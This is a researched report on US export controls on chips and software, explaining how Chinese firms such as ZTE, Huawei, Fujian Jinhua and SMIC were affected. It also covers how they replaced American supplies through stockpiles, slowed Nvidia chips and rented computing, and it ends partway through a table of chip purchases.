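# Chinese dependence on US chips and software, and how sanctioned AI firms replace them

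## The US restrictions and the firms they cover

Chinese companies that build AI systems, phones and servers came to rely on American technology. They trained their models on Nvidia processors, designed their own chips with American software and sold phones that ran Google's Android. Since 2018 the US government has cut many of them off from some or all of this technology, mostly through export controls, which are rules on what suppliers may send abroad and to whom. The companies have responded by stockpiling, buying weaker products that remain legal, renting computers in other countries and switching to Chinese replacements. A restriction's effect depends a lot on its legal form. Some restrictions bind one named company and cover nearly everything it buys, while others apply to all of China but cover only a few products.

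### What goes into an AI product

A chatbot's developer first trains a model by running an enormous number of calculations over text until the model predicts text well. The developer then refines the model (post-training) and runs it for users (inference). All three stages require AI accelerators, chips that perform huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processors, or GPUs, and other chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022.

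Nvidia designs the H100 but does not manufacture it. The chip has about 80 billion transistors, according to *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, a guide from Spheron, which rents out such chips. That is too many to lay out by hand, so designers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to draw the circuits and check them before production. American companies sell most of the leading EDA programs. The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Nvidia uses TSMC in Taiwan, and China's largest foundry is SMIC. Foundries print circuits on silicon with light, a process called lithography. The finest patterns require EUV machines, which their maker is not allowed to sell to China.

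High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is a stack of memory chips beside the accelerator. It determines how fast data reaches the processor, which for a chatbot often matters more than how fast the processor does arithmetic. Nvidia lists the H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory and a transfer rate of 3.35 terabytes per second, so the chip takes about 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory once. A model that fills the memory and needs all of it for every word could therefore give a single user at most about 40 words a second, however fast the processor is.

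Programs reach the chip through a layer of software. Nvidia's is CUDA, and most AI code is written for it. Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, offers its own layer, CANN, for its Ascend accelerators. An operating system does a similar job for a whole phone or computer, giving apps access to the screen, the camera and the network. It also gives a phone maker an app store with most of the apps customers expect.

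### The Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, keeps a list of foreign organisations that suppliers may not provide with US-regulated goods, software or technology without a licence. Suppliers must obtain the licence even if they are outside the United States. For example, a distributor in Singapore needs one to resell an American server to a listed company in Shenzhen.

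Under its rule *License requirements that apply to entities*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can list a firm without proving an offence. It needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the firm has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Those interests include human rights, so the list covers makers of facial-recognition software as well as weapons suppliers. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides. A listed firm can request removal in writing, but this rarely succeeds.

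Each entry specifies which items need a licence and how BIS will judge applications. An entry could cover only a handful of products, but in practice it covers everything under the export regulations, according to Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, a study from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They also found that the vast majority of Chinese entries carry a "presumption of denial", meaning that BIS refuses a licence unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. This is close to a ban, but some firms get softer terms. For Huawei and its affiliates, BIS reviews applications case by case when the item is foreign-made and supports only networks and devices below the 5G level.

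Other US lists stop firms from selling to Americans, borrowing money or using dollars, which the Entity List does not do. *The Urge to Merge* (Goujon, Bouchaud and Qi, 2024), a Rhodium Group analysis, counted more than ten lists that US regulators had used against Chinese companies. One Treasury list freezes a firm's US assets and bars Americans from all dealings with it, another bars Americans only from trading its shares and bonds, and a Pentagon list restricts military purchasing. Huawei and SMIC appear on several of these lists.

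The Entity List also has a large gap. A listing has traditionally applied only to the named legal entity, so an unlisted subsidiary with its own legal identity could keep buying. In September 2025 BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any foreign firm in which listed parties own 50% or more. Their stakes are added together, so holdings of 30% and 20% by two listed parties are enough (*BIS's 50% Rule*, National Law Review, 2026). The Wire China, a business magazine, estimated that the rule would cover more than 20,000 additional companies. But that November BIS suspended the rule for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). It has since extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, matching the extended US-China trade truce, so the gap is still open as of early December 2026.

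### Controls on chips, and how BIS scores them

Under item controls, BIS describes a product by its technical specifications, and the licence requirement applies to every buyer in the countries concerned. An unlisted Chinese internet company can buy ordinary American servers and office software without a licence, but needs one for an H100. A listed company needs a licence for all three.

For AI chips the main specification is total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the definition:

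TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. Computation in AI models consists almost entirely of such steps. The formula includes a 2 because chipmakers' datasheets count each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip can process shorter numbers faster, and including bit length in the formula largely cancels that advantage. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts.

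Working this out for the H100 takes some care. Nvidia's specifications give 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, with an asterisk. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, whereas the legal definition counts only dense calculation, without such skipping. Spheron gives the dense figure as 989. The datasheet has already counted each step twice, so 989 is the value of 2 × MacTOPS, and

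TPP = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

which people usually round to 16,000. Calculating with 8-bit numbers gives the same result (half of 3,958, times 8). Anyone who puts the headline number into the formula gets about 32,000, double the legal score.

The threshold for control is 4,800, so the H100 exceeds it more than three times over. A threshold on TPP alone would be easy to get round, though, since a buyer could order a larger number of small chips. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres (counting only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors). For data-centre chips bound for China the two tests combine like this:

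| TPP | Performance density | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | yes |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 or more | yes |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | 3.2 or more | yes |
| below 1,600 | any | no |

Under the third row, a chip with a TPP just under 2,400 escapes control if its area exceeds about 750 square millimetres, which is very large for a chip. A company that already makes large, fast chips can meet these limits by slowing one down. TPP also doesn't measure memory, the speed of the links between chips or the quality of the software, so a chip with a low TPP can still be good at inference.

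Under a separate control on memory, suppliers have needed a licence since December 2024 to send China high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its package. The control does not cover HBM already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. It mostly hurts Chinese firms that design accelerators and need to buy the memory separately.

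A seller needs a licence to export a chip that scores above the threshold, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can still grant one. Until 2026, BIS reviewed licence applications for sending such chips to China with a presumption of denial. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed that to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The seller must show, among other things, that shipments to China will not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips. The H100 and its successor, the H200, are both below the TPP and bandwidth limits.

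### Goods made outside the United States

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and it used to make Huawei's as well. Controls on goods from the United States alone would have missed most of the relevant trade, so the foreign direct product rule extends licence requirements to certain goods made abroad.

Under the version of the rule for listed firms, the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance sets out two ways a foreign-made item can come under US regulation. The first is that the item is the direct product of specified US-regulated technology or software. The second is that it was made in a foreign plant that is itself the direct product of US technology or software, or has a major component that is. Suppose Huawei designs a phone processor and TSMC manufactures it. No American company handles the chip, but TSMC's production line contains machines based on American technology, which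 satisfies the second condition. Since Huawei is a party to the deal, TSMC needs a US licence to deliver.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule applies only if an item meets both a product test and an end-user test. Huawei must therefore be involved in the deal, and the same production line can serve an unlisted phone company without a licence. On the Entity List, BIS uses footnote 1 to mark Huawei and its affiliates, footnote 4 for firms it connects with supercomputers and advanced computing, and, since December 2024, footnote 5 for firms it connects with advanced chipmaking. The footnote 5 version of the rule covers chipmaking equipment. It largely exempts equipment makers based in a group of countries that includes Japan and the Netherlands, so whether those suppliers can sell to the listed firms depends on their own governments' controls. A similar rule covers AI chips above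 the threshold for any buyer in China.

A foreign company that ignores these rules risks being put on the Entity List itself. To comply, a foundry has to know what it is making, but it sees only a circuit layout and the name of a customer, which may be a front. Since early 2025 BIS has told foundries to presume that any chip made with a 16-nanometre or finer process is a controlled data-centre chip. A foundry can rebut the presumption if an approved designer vouches for the chip's performance scores, or if the foundry itself or an approved packaging company attests that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, well under half the H100's count. BIS tightened the controls on foundries again in November 2026.

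The same reasoning led BIS to warn in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" the regulations, according to law-firm commentary in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. If a chip was made using US technology without a licence, BIS can treat later dealings in it as violations too.

### The main steps since 2018

- April 2018. The Commerce Department forbade American companies to supply ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, and lifted the ban in July. It used a denial order, a penalty for breaking export rules, and not the Entity List.
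- May 2019. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List.
- October 2019. BIS listed 28 Chinese companies and agencies over the repression of Uighurs in Xinjiang. Elegant (2019), in *3 of China’s Leading A.I. Firms Land on U.S.’s Latest Blacklist*, picked out SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, start-ups that investors then valued at nearly $14 billion between them.
- May and August 2020. BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei's chip supply in two steps. The May version covered chips that Huawei had designed itself, and TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei after it. The wider version, which the Bureau of Industry and Security dates to August 17, closed the remaining route, which was to buy chips that other companies had designed.
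- October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the controls on AI chips, and on computers that contain them, for China as a whole. BIS also restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip plants. The stated reason was China's military modernisation, including its policy of drawing on civilian technology for the armed forces.
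- October 2023. BIS rewrote the chip control in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped a test of how fast chips exchange data, which Nvidia had met by slowing the links on its chips for China, and brought in performance density. BIS also listed 13 more entities involved in developing AI, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.
- December 2024. BIS added the memory control, two new foreign direct product rules and 140 entries on the Entity List, a package that the law firm behind Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* read as an attempt to close loopholes.
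- 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In April it had begun to require licences for the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China, and it agreed in the summer to grant them.
- January 2026. Case-by-case review began for chips of the H200 class. President Trump had announced in December that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, as recounted in the Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).
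- November 2026. BIS extended the controls to remote access, so that suppliers need a licence for chips going to a data centre anywhere that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power, or about 750 H100s by the count in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Nvidia said the next day that it had stopped its licensed shipments to China.

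BIS tightened its restrictions almost continuously from 2019 to 2024 and has alternately loosened and tightened them in the two years since. A Chinese company that planned its purchases around the rules in any one month would have found its plans out of date within a year, which is a reason to buy early and to look for suppliers that Washington does not control.

### How many firms

According to Albertson and colleagues, the Entity List has grown from four firms in 1997 to 3,313 firms from 88 countries. Chinese firms are the largest national group, with 1,097, slightly ahead of Russian firms. Before 2018, BIS never added more than 25 Chinese firms in a year. Since then it has added an average of 140 a year, with peaks of 204 in 2020, 183 in 2023 and 308 in 2024.

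These totals are rough. Albertson and colleagues count 1,227 entries with an address in China. Goujon and colleagues counted 715 in July 2024, and part of the difference is the batch that BIS added that December. The number of entries also differs from the number of companies, because a large group can have dozens of entries, one for each listed subsidiary, while its unlisted subsidiaries are not counted. Firms are listed for many reasons, including, in 2020, construction work on disputed reefs in the South China Sea. Chip designers, foundries, server makers and a few developers of AI software matter most for AI, and they are a small part of the total.

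### Three measures of recovery

Whether one of these firms has recovered depends on the measure used. The least demanding measure is whether the firm still operates. The second is whether its revenue has returned to its level before the restriction. The third is whether its products have regained their technical position relative to those of its rivals.

Albertson and colleagues estimate that being placed on the Entity List cuts a Chinese firm's revenue by about 58% and its workforce by a third. They find no significant effect on its solvency ratio, a measure of financial strength that can help predict whether a firm will survive. The typical listed firm in their sample shrank but stayed in business. Survival is also weak evidence of a firm's own strength where state banks and local governments are willing to pay to keep it open.

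Sales figures are readily available but can be misleading. In a growing market, a firm that has regained its old revenue may still be far behind where it would have been without the restrictions, so statistical studies compare listed firms with similar unlisted ones. A firm can also recover lost revenue by entering a different business, which helps its shareholders and staff but does not mean that it has replaced the American part it lost.

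Technical level is the hardest to judge because rival chips keep improving. A Chinese accelerator with a TPP of 16,000 would have matched Nvidia's best in 2022. The same chip would now be far behind, since by November 2026 even the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026). Where a restriction keeps Nvidia out of the Chinese market, a local chipmaker can sell far more than it used to even as its products fall further behind.

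## Why losing US supplies can stop a Chinese firm

Some Chinese firms have carried on almost as before after losing their American suppliers, while others shut down within weeks. Much of the difference comes from what the firm was buying and who else sells it. Phones are a useful example because they need nearly everything an AI server needs, plus an operating system with an app store, and because the United States has cut off two large Chinese phone makers, ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in stages from 2019.

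### The supply chain of a phone

In late 2018 only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7-nanometre processors, then the most advanced available (a smaller number means finer circuits). Both companies designed these chips themselves and paid TSMC to manufacture them, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Huawei was one of the world's best phone-chip designers, but it still needed foreign suppliers at nearly every other stage of making a chip.

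Chip design starts with electronic design automation (EDA) software. Reuters (2020) reported that HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, relied on software from American companies such as Cadence and Synopsys. CSIS found that every company with mature software for 7-nanometre design is American, and that US rules have barred these companies since 2020 from renewing Huawei's licences or sending it updates. Losing this access harms a firm gradually, because people can copy software and keep using old versions. Industry officials told CSIS that Huawei had most likely used pirated American tools to design the processor of its 2023 flagship phone.

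A phone maker that cannot design a processor has to buy one. ZTE bought 70% of its smartphone chips from the American company Qualcomm, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school magazine. MediaTek in Taiwan also sells phone processors. Reuters considered HiSilicon's the only Chinese processors as good as Qualcomm's, but Huawei kept those for its own phones. When a chip supplier withdraws, deliveries end at once, and the phone maker can keep making phones only until its stock runs out.

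A company that designs its own processors needs a foundry to make them, and without one it has no new chips to sell. In 2020 only TSMC and Samsung made 7-nanometre chips in volume. Moving a design from one foundry to another is slow because each has its own rules for laying out circuits. China's SMIC could not replace TSMC in 2020, though it was selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022.

The foundries in turn buy their machines from a handful of companies. Three American firms, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, sell much of the equipment that deposits, etches and inspects the layers of a chip, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of complete EUV machines. Industry experts told CSIS in 2023 that all Chinese toolmakers together could produce less than 10% of the types of advanced machine that a 7-nanometre plant needs. Chinese toolmakers' share of the Chinese market rose from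 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Their gains were probably mostly in equipment for older kinds of chips. McGuire (2025) testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives that advanced Chinese plants still relied on tools, components and servicing from the United States and its allies. A plant that loses its toolmakers can keep running the machines it has, at least until they need parts or repairs, but it will struggle to expand.

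Phones and servers also need working memory, or DRAM. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. CXMT, the leading Chinese producer, had about 4% of the market in the second quarter of 2025, according to a Reuters figure repeated by AppleMagazine. A Chinese phone maker that loses Micron can usually buy from the Korean firms instead. Huawei could not do so officially after August 2020, because the foreign direct product rule covers their sales to Huawei. SK Hynix said it had stopped doing business with Huawei, yet its chips were found in Huawei's 2023 phone. Memory chips are standard goods that pass through many traders, which may be why a ban on them is evaded more than a ban on foundry work.

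A US ban can cut a Chinese phone maker off from Google's app store and apps, which require an agreement with Google and which customers outside China expect. It cannot take away the core of Android, which Google publishes free of charge. In April 2018, according to a Reuters report on Radio Farda, ZTE was discussing the effect of its ban with Google, and officials at two US mobile operators would not say what they would do if ZTE could no longer send Android updates to phones already in use. ZTE had shipped 46.4 million phones the year before. When Huawei lost Google's services in 2019, its sales suffered far more abroad than in China, where phones already did without them.

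Programs on AI servers usually depend on Nvidia's CUDA software. The United States could hardly recall the many copies already in use, but CUDA runs only on Nvidia's chips. A Chinese AI company that loses those chips therefore has to adapt much of its code before it can use a Chinese accelerator.

### Why one missing part is enough

American parts made up 10 to 15% of ZTE's production costs, according to an analyst in a Bloomberg report that The Star (2018) carried. Knowledge at Wharton put the American share of its components higher, at more than a quarter. These shares are a poor guide to the damage from losing the parts, because ZTE could not sell a phone without a processor. If it lost a tenth of its inputs, it could lose nearly all of its sales. Some analysts argued that ZTE could buy most of its chips from Chinese suppliers. Madden replied in an industry column, *The impact of the ban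 on exports to ZTE*, that most of the chips was not enough, because the key components were very difficult to find in China.

Even where another company sells a suitable part, switching takes time. A phone with a different processor needs a new circuit board and driver software. Engineers then have to test it on the networks it will use, and regulators and mobile operators run their own checks. The process usually takes months, and longer for network equipment, which operators expect to keep for many years. A firm therefore avoids a break in production only if its stock lasts until the switch is complete. ZTE's stock of raw materials was generally about a twelfth of its yearly chip purchases. Asia Times (2018) estimated that this would cover one month of production, or two with the stock held by ZTE's agents.

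Until 2020, Chinese firms could often avoid US restrictions by buying from outside the United States. Morrison Foerster's *The Commerce Department Modifies “Direct Product Rule”* explains that a foreign-made chip generally fell outside US rules if controlled American content made up less than 25% of it. The machines used to make the chip did not count as content. In 2020, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule so that the use of American machines could bring Huawei's chips under US rules.

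The foundries could not easily do without American machines. During TSMC's *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), an analyst asked whether the company could build an advanced plant without American technology within five or ten years. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, answered that advancing the technology that way would be extremely difficult and that TSMC was not trying to do it.

### ZTE in 2018

The US banned ZTE from access to US-regulated goods as a punishment. In March 2017 the company had admitted 380 violations of US export rules, in a case that covered sales to Iran and shipments to North Korea, and had agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also imposed a seven-year ban, but suspended it on condition that ZTE behave. According to the BIS *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order*, ZTE told the US government in two letters, one before the settlement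 and one after, that it had disciplined or would discipline 39 employees. It had not sent the employees letters of reprimand, and all but one of those who should have lost money received their bonuses. ZTE argued that it would have been irrational to lie, since the ban "would effectively destroy the Company". BIS activated the ban on April 15, 2018.

According to the law firm Steptoe, the order barred ZTE from any transaction involving US-regulated hardware, software or technology, and restricted what anyone else could do for it. Twenty-four days later, on May 9, ZTE told investors in its *Inside Information Announcement* (2018) that its "major operating activities" had ceased. It still had enough cash. Analysts had estimated that its stock of parts would last one to two months. It probably stopped a little sooner because an assembly line stops when the scarcest essential part runs out, which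 can happen long before the average part does.

Politics ended the ban. On May 13 President Trump tweeted that he and Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE back into business, and the Commerce Department reached a deal on June 7, according to the Benton Institute's *Commerce Dept Lifts Ban on US Suppliers Selling to Chinese Firm ZTE*. Under the terms in ZTE's *Inside Information Announcement and Resumption of Trading* (2018), the company had to:

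- pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow
- replace its whole board within 30 days
- dismiss everyone at the level of senior vice president or above
- accept a new ban, suspended for ten years.

BIS lifted the old ban in July, after ZTE made the deposit. By then ZTE had paid about $1.9 billion, including the $892 million that the Commerce Department (2018) counted from the 2017 settlement but excluding the money in escrow.

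ZTE's *2018 Annual Report Summary and Results Announcement* shows the effect on quarterly revenue, which fell 57%, from 27.5 billion yuan in the first quarter to 11.9 billion in the second, then recovered to 19.3 billion and 26.7 billion. Revenue for the year was down 21%, and the company lost 6.98 billion yuan after a profit of 4.6 billion in 2017. It shut nine subsidiaries, according to Caixin's *Clash With Washington Drove ZTE $1 Billion Into the Red Last Year* (2019). The $1 billion fine, well over 6 billion yuan, cost ZTE more than the stoppage did in its worst quarter, the second, when the company lost about 2.4 billion yuan before one-off items.

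ZTE's revenue had nearly recovered within two quarters of the ban's end. ZTE recovered by buying the same American parts again for the same products, so its rebound does not show that a Chinese firm can replace them. The suspended ban also gave ZTE a strong reason to obey BIS for a decade.

### Fujian Jinhua in 2018

Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018) describes Fujian Jinhua as a state-backed start-up within months of its deadline to start full production of DRAM, which China was buying almost entirely from abroad. The company had a $6 billion plant, about 1,000 staff and a pilot line that produced 5,000 usable wafers a month, against a target of 60,000. The Taiwanese chipmaker UMC was developing the technology with it.

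BIS put Jinhua on the Entity List on October 30, 2018, and adopted a policy of presumptively denying license applications for any item covered by the export regulations. According to the Commerce Department's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018), BIS acted because Jinhua's output, probably based on American technology, threatened the US companies that supply memory for military systems. The US Justice Department also charged Jinhua and UMC with stealing trade secrets from Micron.

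Applied Materials' staff left Fujian Jinhua's plant on the day the US announced the ban, and KLA and Lam Research recalled their engineers, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. ASML, a Dutch company, left within days and abandoned its work on a second assembly line, though it is unclear whether US rules required this. UMC suspended its research for Jinhua on October 31. By early 2019, more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers UMC had sent were back in Taiwan, and Jinhua was due to halt production by March because it was running out of imported materials, according to press reports collected in Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*.

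Jinhua tried to buy replacement equipment from Japan and South Korea, and Naura, a Beijing toolmaker, kept delivering. But Jinhua needed a complete set of machines and people who knew how to tune them. Linley Gwennap, a chip analyst quoted in DW's *US bans sales to Fujian Jinhua*, called it "pretty much impossible" to build a leading-edge plant without the three American toolmakers. Jinhua also had no established product whose sales could pay for a long delay.

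Jinhua's managers hoped for a rescue like ZTE's, but none came. UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, but in February 2024 a US judge found Jinhua not guilty, the South China Morning Post reported. The acquittal came more than five years after the listing, which had never depended on a conviction. Nikkei Asia had already reported that Huawei engineers were helping to refit Jinhua's plant to make processors for Huawei, according to Lu in *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei*.

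### Huawei in 2019 and 2020

BIS listed Huawei in May 2019, but the company hardly slowed down at first. It shipped about 240 million phones that year and was the world's largest phone maker by the summer of 2020. CSIS found that the American companies Intel, Qualcomm and Xilinx kept selling it many types of advanced chips, which the listing did not cover because they were made outside the United States. Huawei was also replacing American chips with its own designs, made by foreign foundries. Industry sources told CSIS that these replacements were the main reason American suppliers were losing revenue. For that first year, the listing gave Huawei a reason to replace American chips but did not stop foreign foundries from making the replacements.

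Then Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said in the Commerce Department's *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List* (2020) that Huawei's effort to replace US supplies was "still dependent on U.S. technologies". On May 15, 2020, BIS announced a rule restricting the supply of chips designed by Huawei. Foundries could still deliver chips already in production if they shipped them within 120 days, and TSMC planned no shipments to Huawei after September 14.

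Huawei had been TSMC's second-largest customer, according to Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020). TSMC still forecast in July that its revenue would grow by more than 20% in 2020, because other customers wanted the same production lines. A foundry with spare leading-edge capacity can find buyers within a quarter or two, but Huawei could not find another foundry at that level. This is one reason TSMC had little to gain from resisting the rule.

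For three more months, Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies, and it stockpiled heavily until BIS closed that route in August. On August 7, Richard Yu, head of Huawei's consumer business, said that its phones had "no chip supply" and that shipments would fall slightly below the previous year's 240 million (Barrett, 2020, *The U.S. wanted to starve Huawei of chips. It’s working*). The stockpile delayed the worst of the damage, perhaps until March or April 2021, according to an estimate cited by Fortune (2020).

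Huawei's revenue fell by 28.5% from 2020 to 2021. The direct loss of sales was somewhat smaller, because Huawei had sold Honor, its brand of cheaper phones, partly to save chips for network equipment and its best phones. It also sold its Intel-based server business. Early in 2023 it hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, an eighth of what it sold in 2019.

Even then, the cut-off was incomplete. Between November 2020 and April 2021 the Commerce Department approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers, according to documents that Reuters analysed and CSIS cites. Suppliers may have shipped much less. CSIS describes the licensed chips as less advanced, and they probably helped Huawei's other businesses more than its flagship phones.

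### Why the damage differed

The bans on ZTE, on Jinhua and on Huawei in 2019 all covered nearly everything under US export regulations, but ZTE stopped operating in under a month, Jinhua never reached full production and Huawei shipped 240 million phones. I think the outcomes differed mainly because of whether each firm could get the missing item from a supplier the rule didn't cover, and how long it could wait. Huawei had its own processor designs and a foundry in Taiwan that was still allowed to make them. ZTE had no such designs, and Jinhua needed the machines that the American companies made.

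The wording mattered more for SMIC. BIS listed the foundry in December 2020, but set a presumption of licence denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below. Nearly all machines that can make such chips can also make older ones, and industry sources told CSIS that plants sometimes reuse more than 90% of their equipment between generations. Suppliers could therefore truthfully state that a machine was not uniquely required. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the Commerce Department approved 188 licences for SMIC's suppliers, worth nearly $42 billion. The listing reliably blocked little except EUV machines, which come from the Netherlands, so keeping them out of China depended on the Dutch government.

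The layer of supply a firm loses also affects how quickly the loss disrupts it and how easily it can recover. A lack of components stopped ZTE's production within weeks, but production restarted soon after deliveries resumed. Losing the toolmakers does less immediate harm to a plant that is already running but may do more in the long term, because the plant needs new machines to add capacity or make finer circuits.

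Washington has continued to restrict chipmaking tools, though not always through the Entity List. In April 2026 the Commerce Department restricted supplies to Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, by writing to an American manufacturer, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours tight controls. A month earlier, Reuters had reported that Hua Hong had developed the ability to make 7-nanometre chips. It was unclear at the time whether other American manufacturers had received such letters. If only one did, Hua Hong's losses depend on whether another company sells an equivalent machine.

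## Stockpiles, reduced-performance chips and rented computing

Replacing an American part usually takes years. To have something to sell in the meantime, Chinese firms have legally bought parts before a ban took effect, bought slower chips that Nvidia designed to fit the rules, and rented computers in other countries. These measures are temporary because stocks run down or age, and the US government changed the rules on slower chips in 2023 and 2025 and on rentals in November 2026.

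### Stockpiles

Huawei bought heavily in the three months between the US rules of May and August 2020. CSIS describes the stock it built up as enormous, and after August it was one of the company's few remaining sources of advanced chips. How long a stock lasts depends on how fast the firm uses it:

years of supply = stock ÷ yearly use

A phone maker with 120 million processors in stock would use them up in six months if it sold 240 million phones a year, as Huawei did in 2019. At 30 million phones a year, the number Huawei hoped to sell in 2023, they would last four years. The 120 million figure is illustrative, but it fits an estimate cited by Fortune that Huawei would run short about six months after TSMC's last deliveries. Selling Honor therefore made sense for Huawei, which gave up most of its phone business to make its stock last longer. A four-year supply is less useful than it seems,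 though, because by the fourth year the firm would be selling phones with four-year-old chips.

Dividing a stockpile by current annual use overestimates how long it will last if production is growing. Suppose a maker of AI accelerators has four units of memory, enough for four years at this year's rate, and doubles its output every year. It uses one unit in the first year and two in the second, leaving one for the third year, when it needs four. The stock runs out after two years and three months.

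Huawei faces a version of this problem with its Ascend accelerators. TSMC made the processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) for the earliest Ascend chips, before the 2020 cut-off. Ascend chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which US export controls have covered since December 2024. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 attempt by the newsletter ChinaTalk to count every AI chip available to Chinese firms, put Huawei's output since early 2024 at roughly 600,000 of its 910B chips and 650,000 of the newer 910C. Keeping up that pace depends on memory. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. Part of that fall would come from Nvidia's own growth.

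Chipmaking machines last much longer than components, so those bought early can stay useful for years. CSIS found that SMIC legally acquired all the equipment it needed for 7-nanometre chips despite the early US restrictions. According to industry sources, BIS typically refused licences for SMIC's most advanced plants only after August 2021. In October 2022 it also cut off spare parts and servicing, hoping to force Chinese plants to close their advanced lines or convert them to older chips. SMIC improved its process anyway and made the processor for Huawei's 2023 flagship phone. CSIS concluded that the October 2022 controls, and the Japanese and Dutch ones that followed, should have come earlier.

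An AI developer can keep using the accelerators it stockpiles, whereas a phone maker uses up its chips in the phones it sells. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, stockpiled Nvidia chips before the bans and trained its models inside China, according to Financial Times sources cited in the Russian trade site ServerNews' *Alibaba и ByteDance натренировались тренировать передовые ИИ-модели в ЦОД Юго-Восточной Азии*. But stockpiled chips fall behind newer ones. Nvidia's B200, from its later Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000, more than twice that of the chips DeepSeek could buy legally in 2023.

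### Chips that Nvidia slowed down for China

The October 2022 controls restricted a chip only if it was fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the chip-to-chip links on its A100 and H100, left their arithmetic speed roughly unchanged, and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800.

Slow links matter most in training, when thousands of chips work on one model and must constantly exchange intermediate results. Chips sit idle while they wait for data, but programmers can reduce the waiting by rearranging the calculation so that the chips exchange less. DeepSeek relied on H800s for V3 and R1, the models that made it famous, according to Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They treat this as evidence that China can innovate under constraint. This is fair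 for slow links, but an H800 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so V3 and R1 show little about how a developer would manage with chips that are slow at arithmetic.

BIS dropped its link-speed test in October 2023, and the H800, with a TPP close to 16,000, was more than three times the new threshold. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the arithmetic power of the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100. That gives the H20 a TPP of about 2,370, just under the 2,400 line above which the limit on performance density becomes much stricter. Nvidia gave the H20 unusually fast memory, which BIS's score does not measure.

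The table shows ChinaTalk's estimates of Chinese purchases of these chips, using data from Epoch AI. The last column converts them into H100 equivalents, based on peak speed with 8-bit numbers.

| Chip | Legal for sale to China | What Nvidia reduced | Number bought | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | until October 2023 | links between chips | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | until October 2023 | links between chips | 116,000 | 116,000 |
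| H20 | until April 2025, then by licence | arithmetic | 1.5 million | 224,000 |

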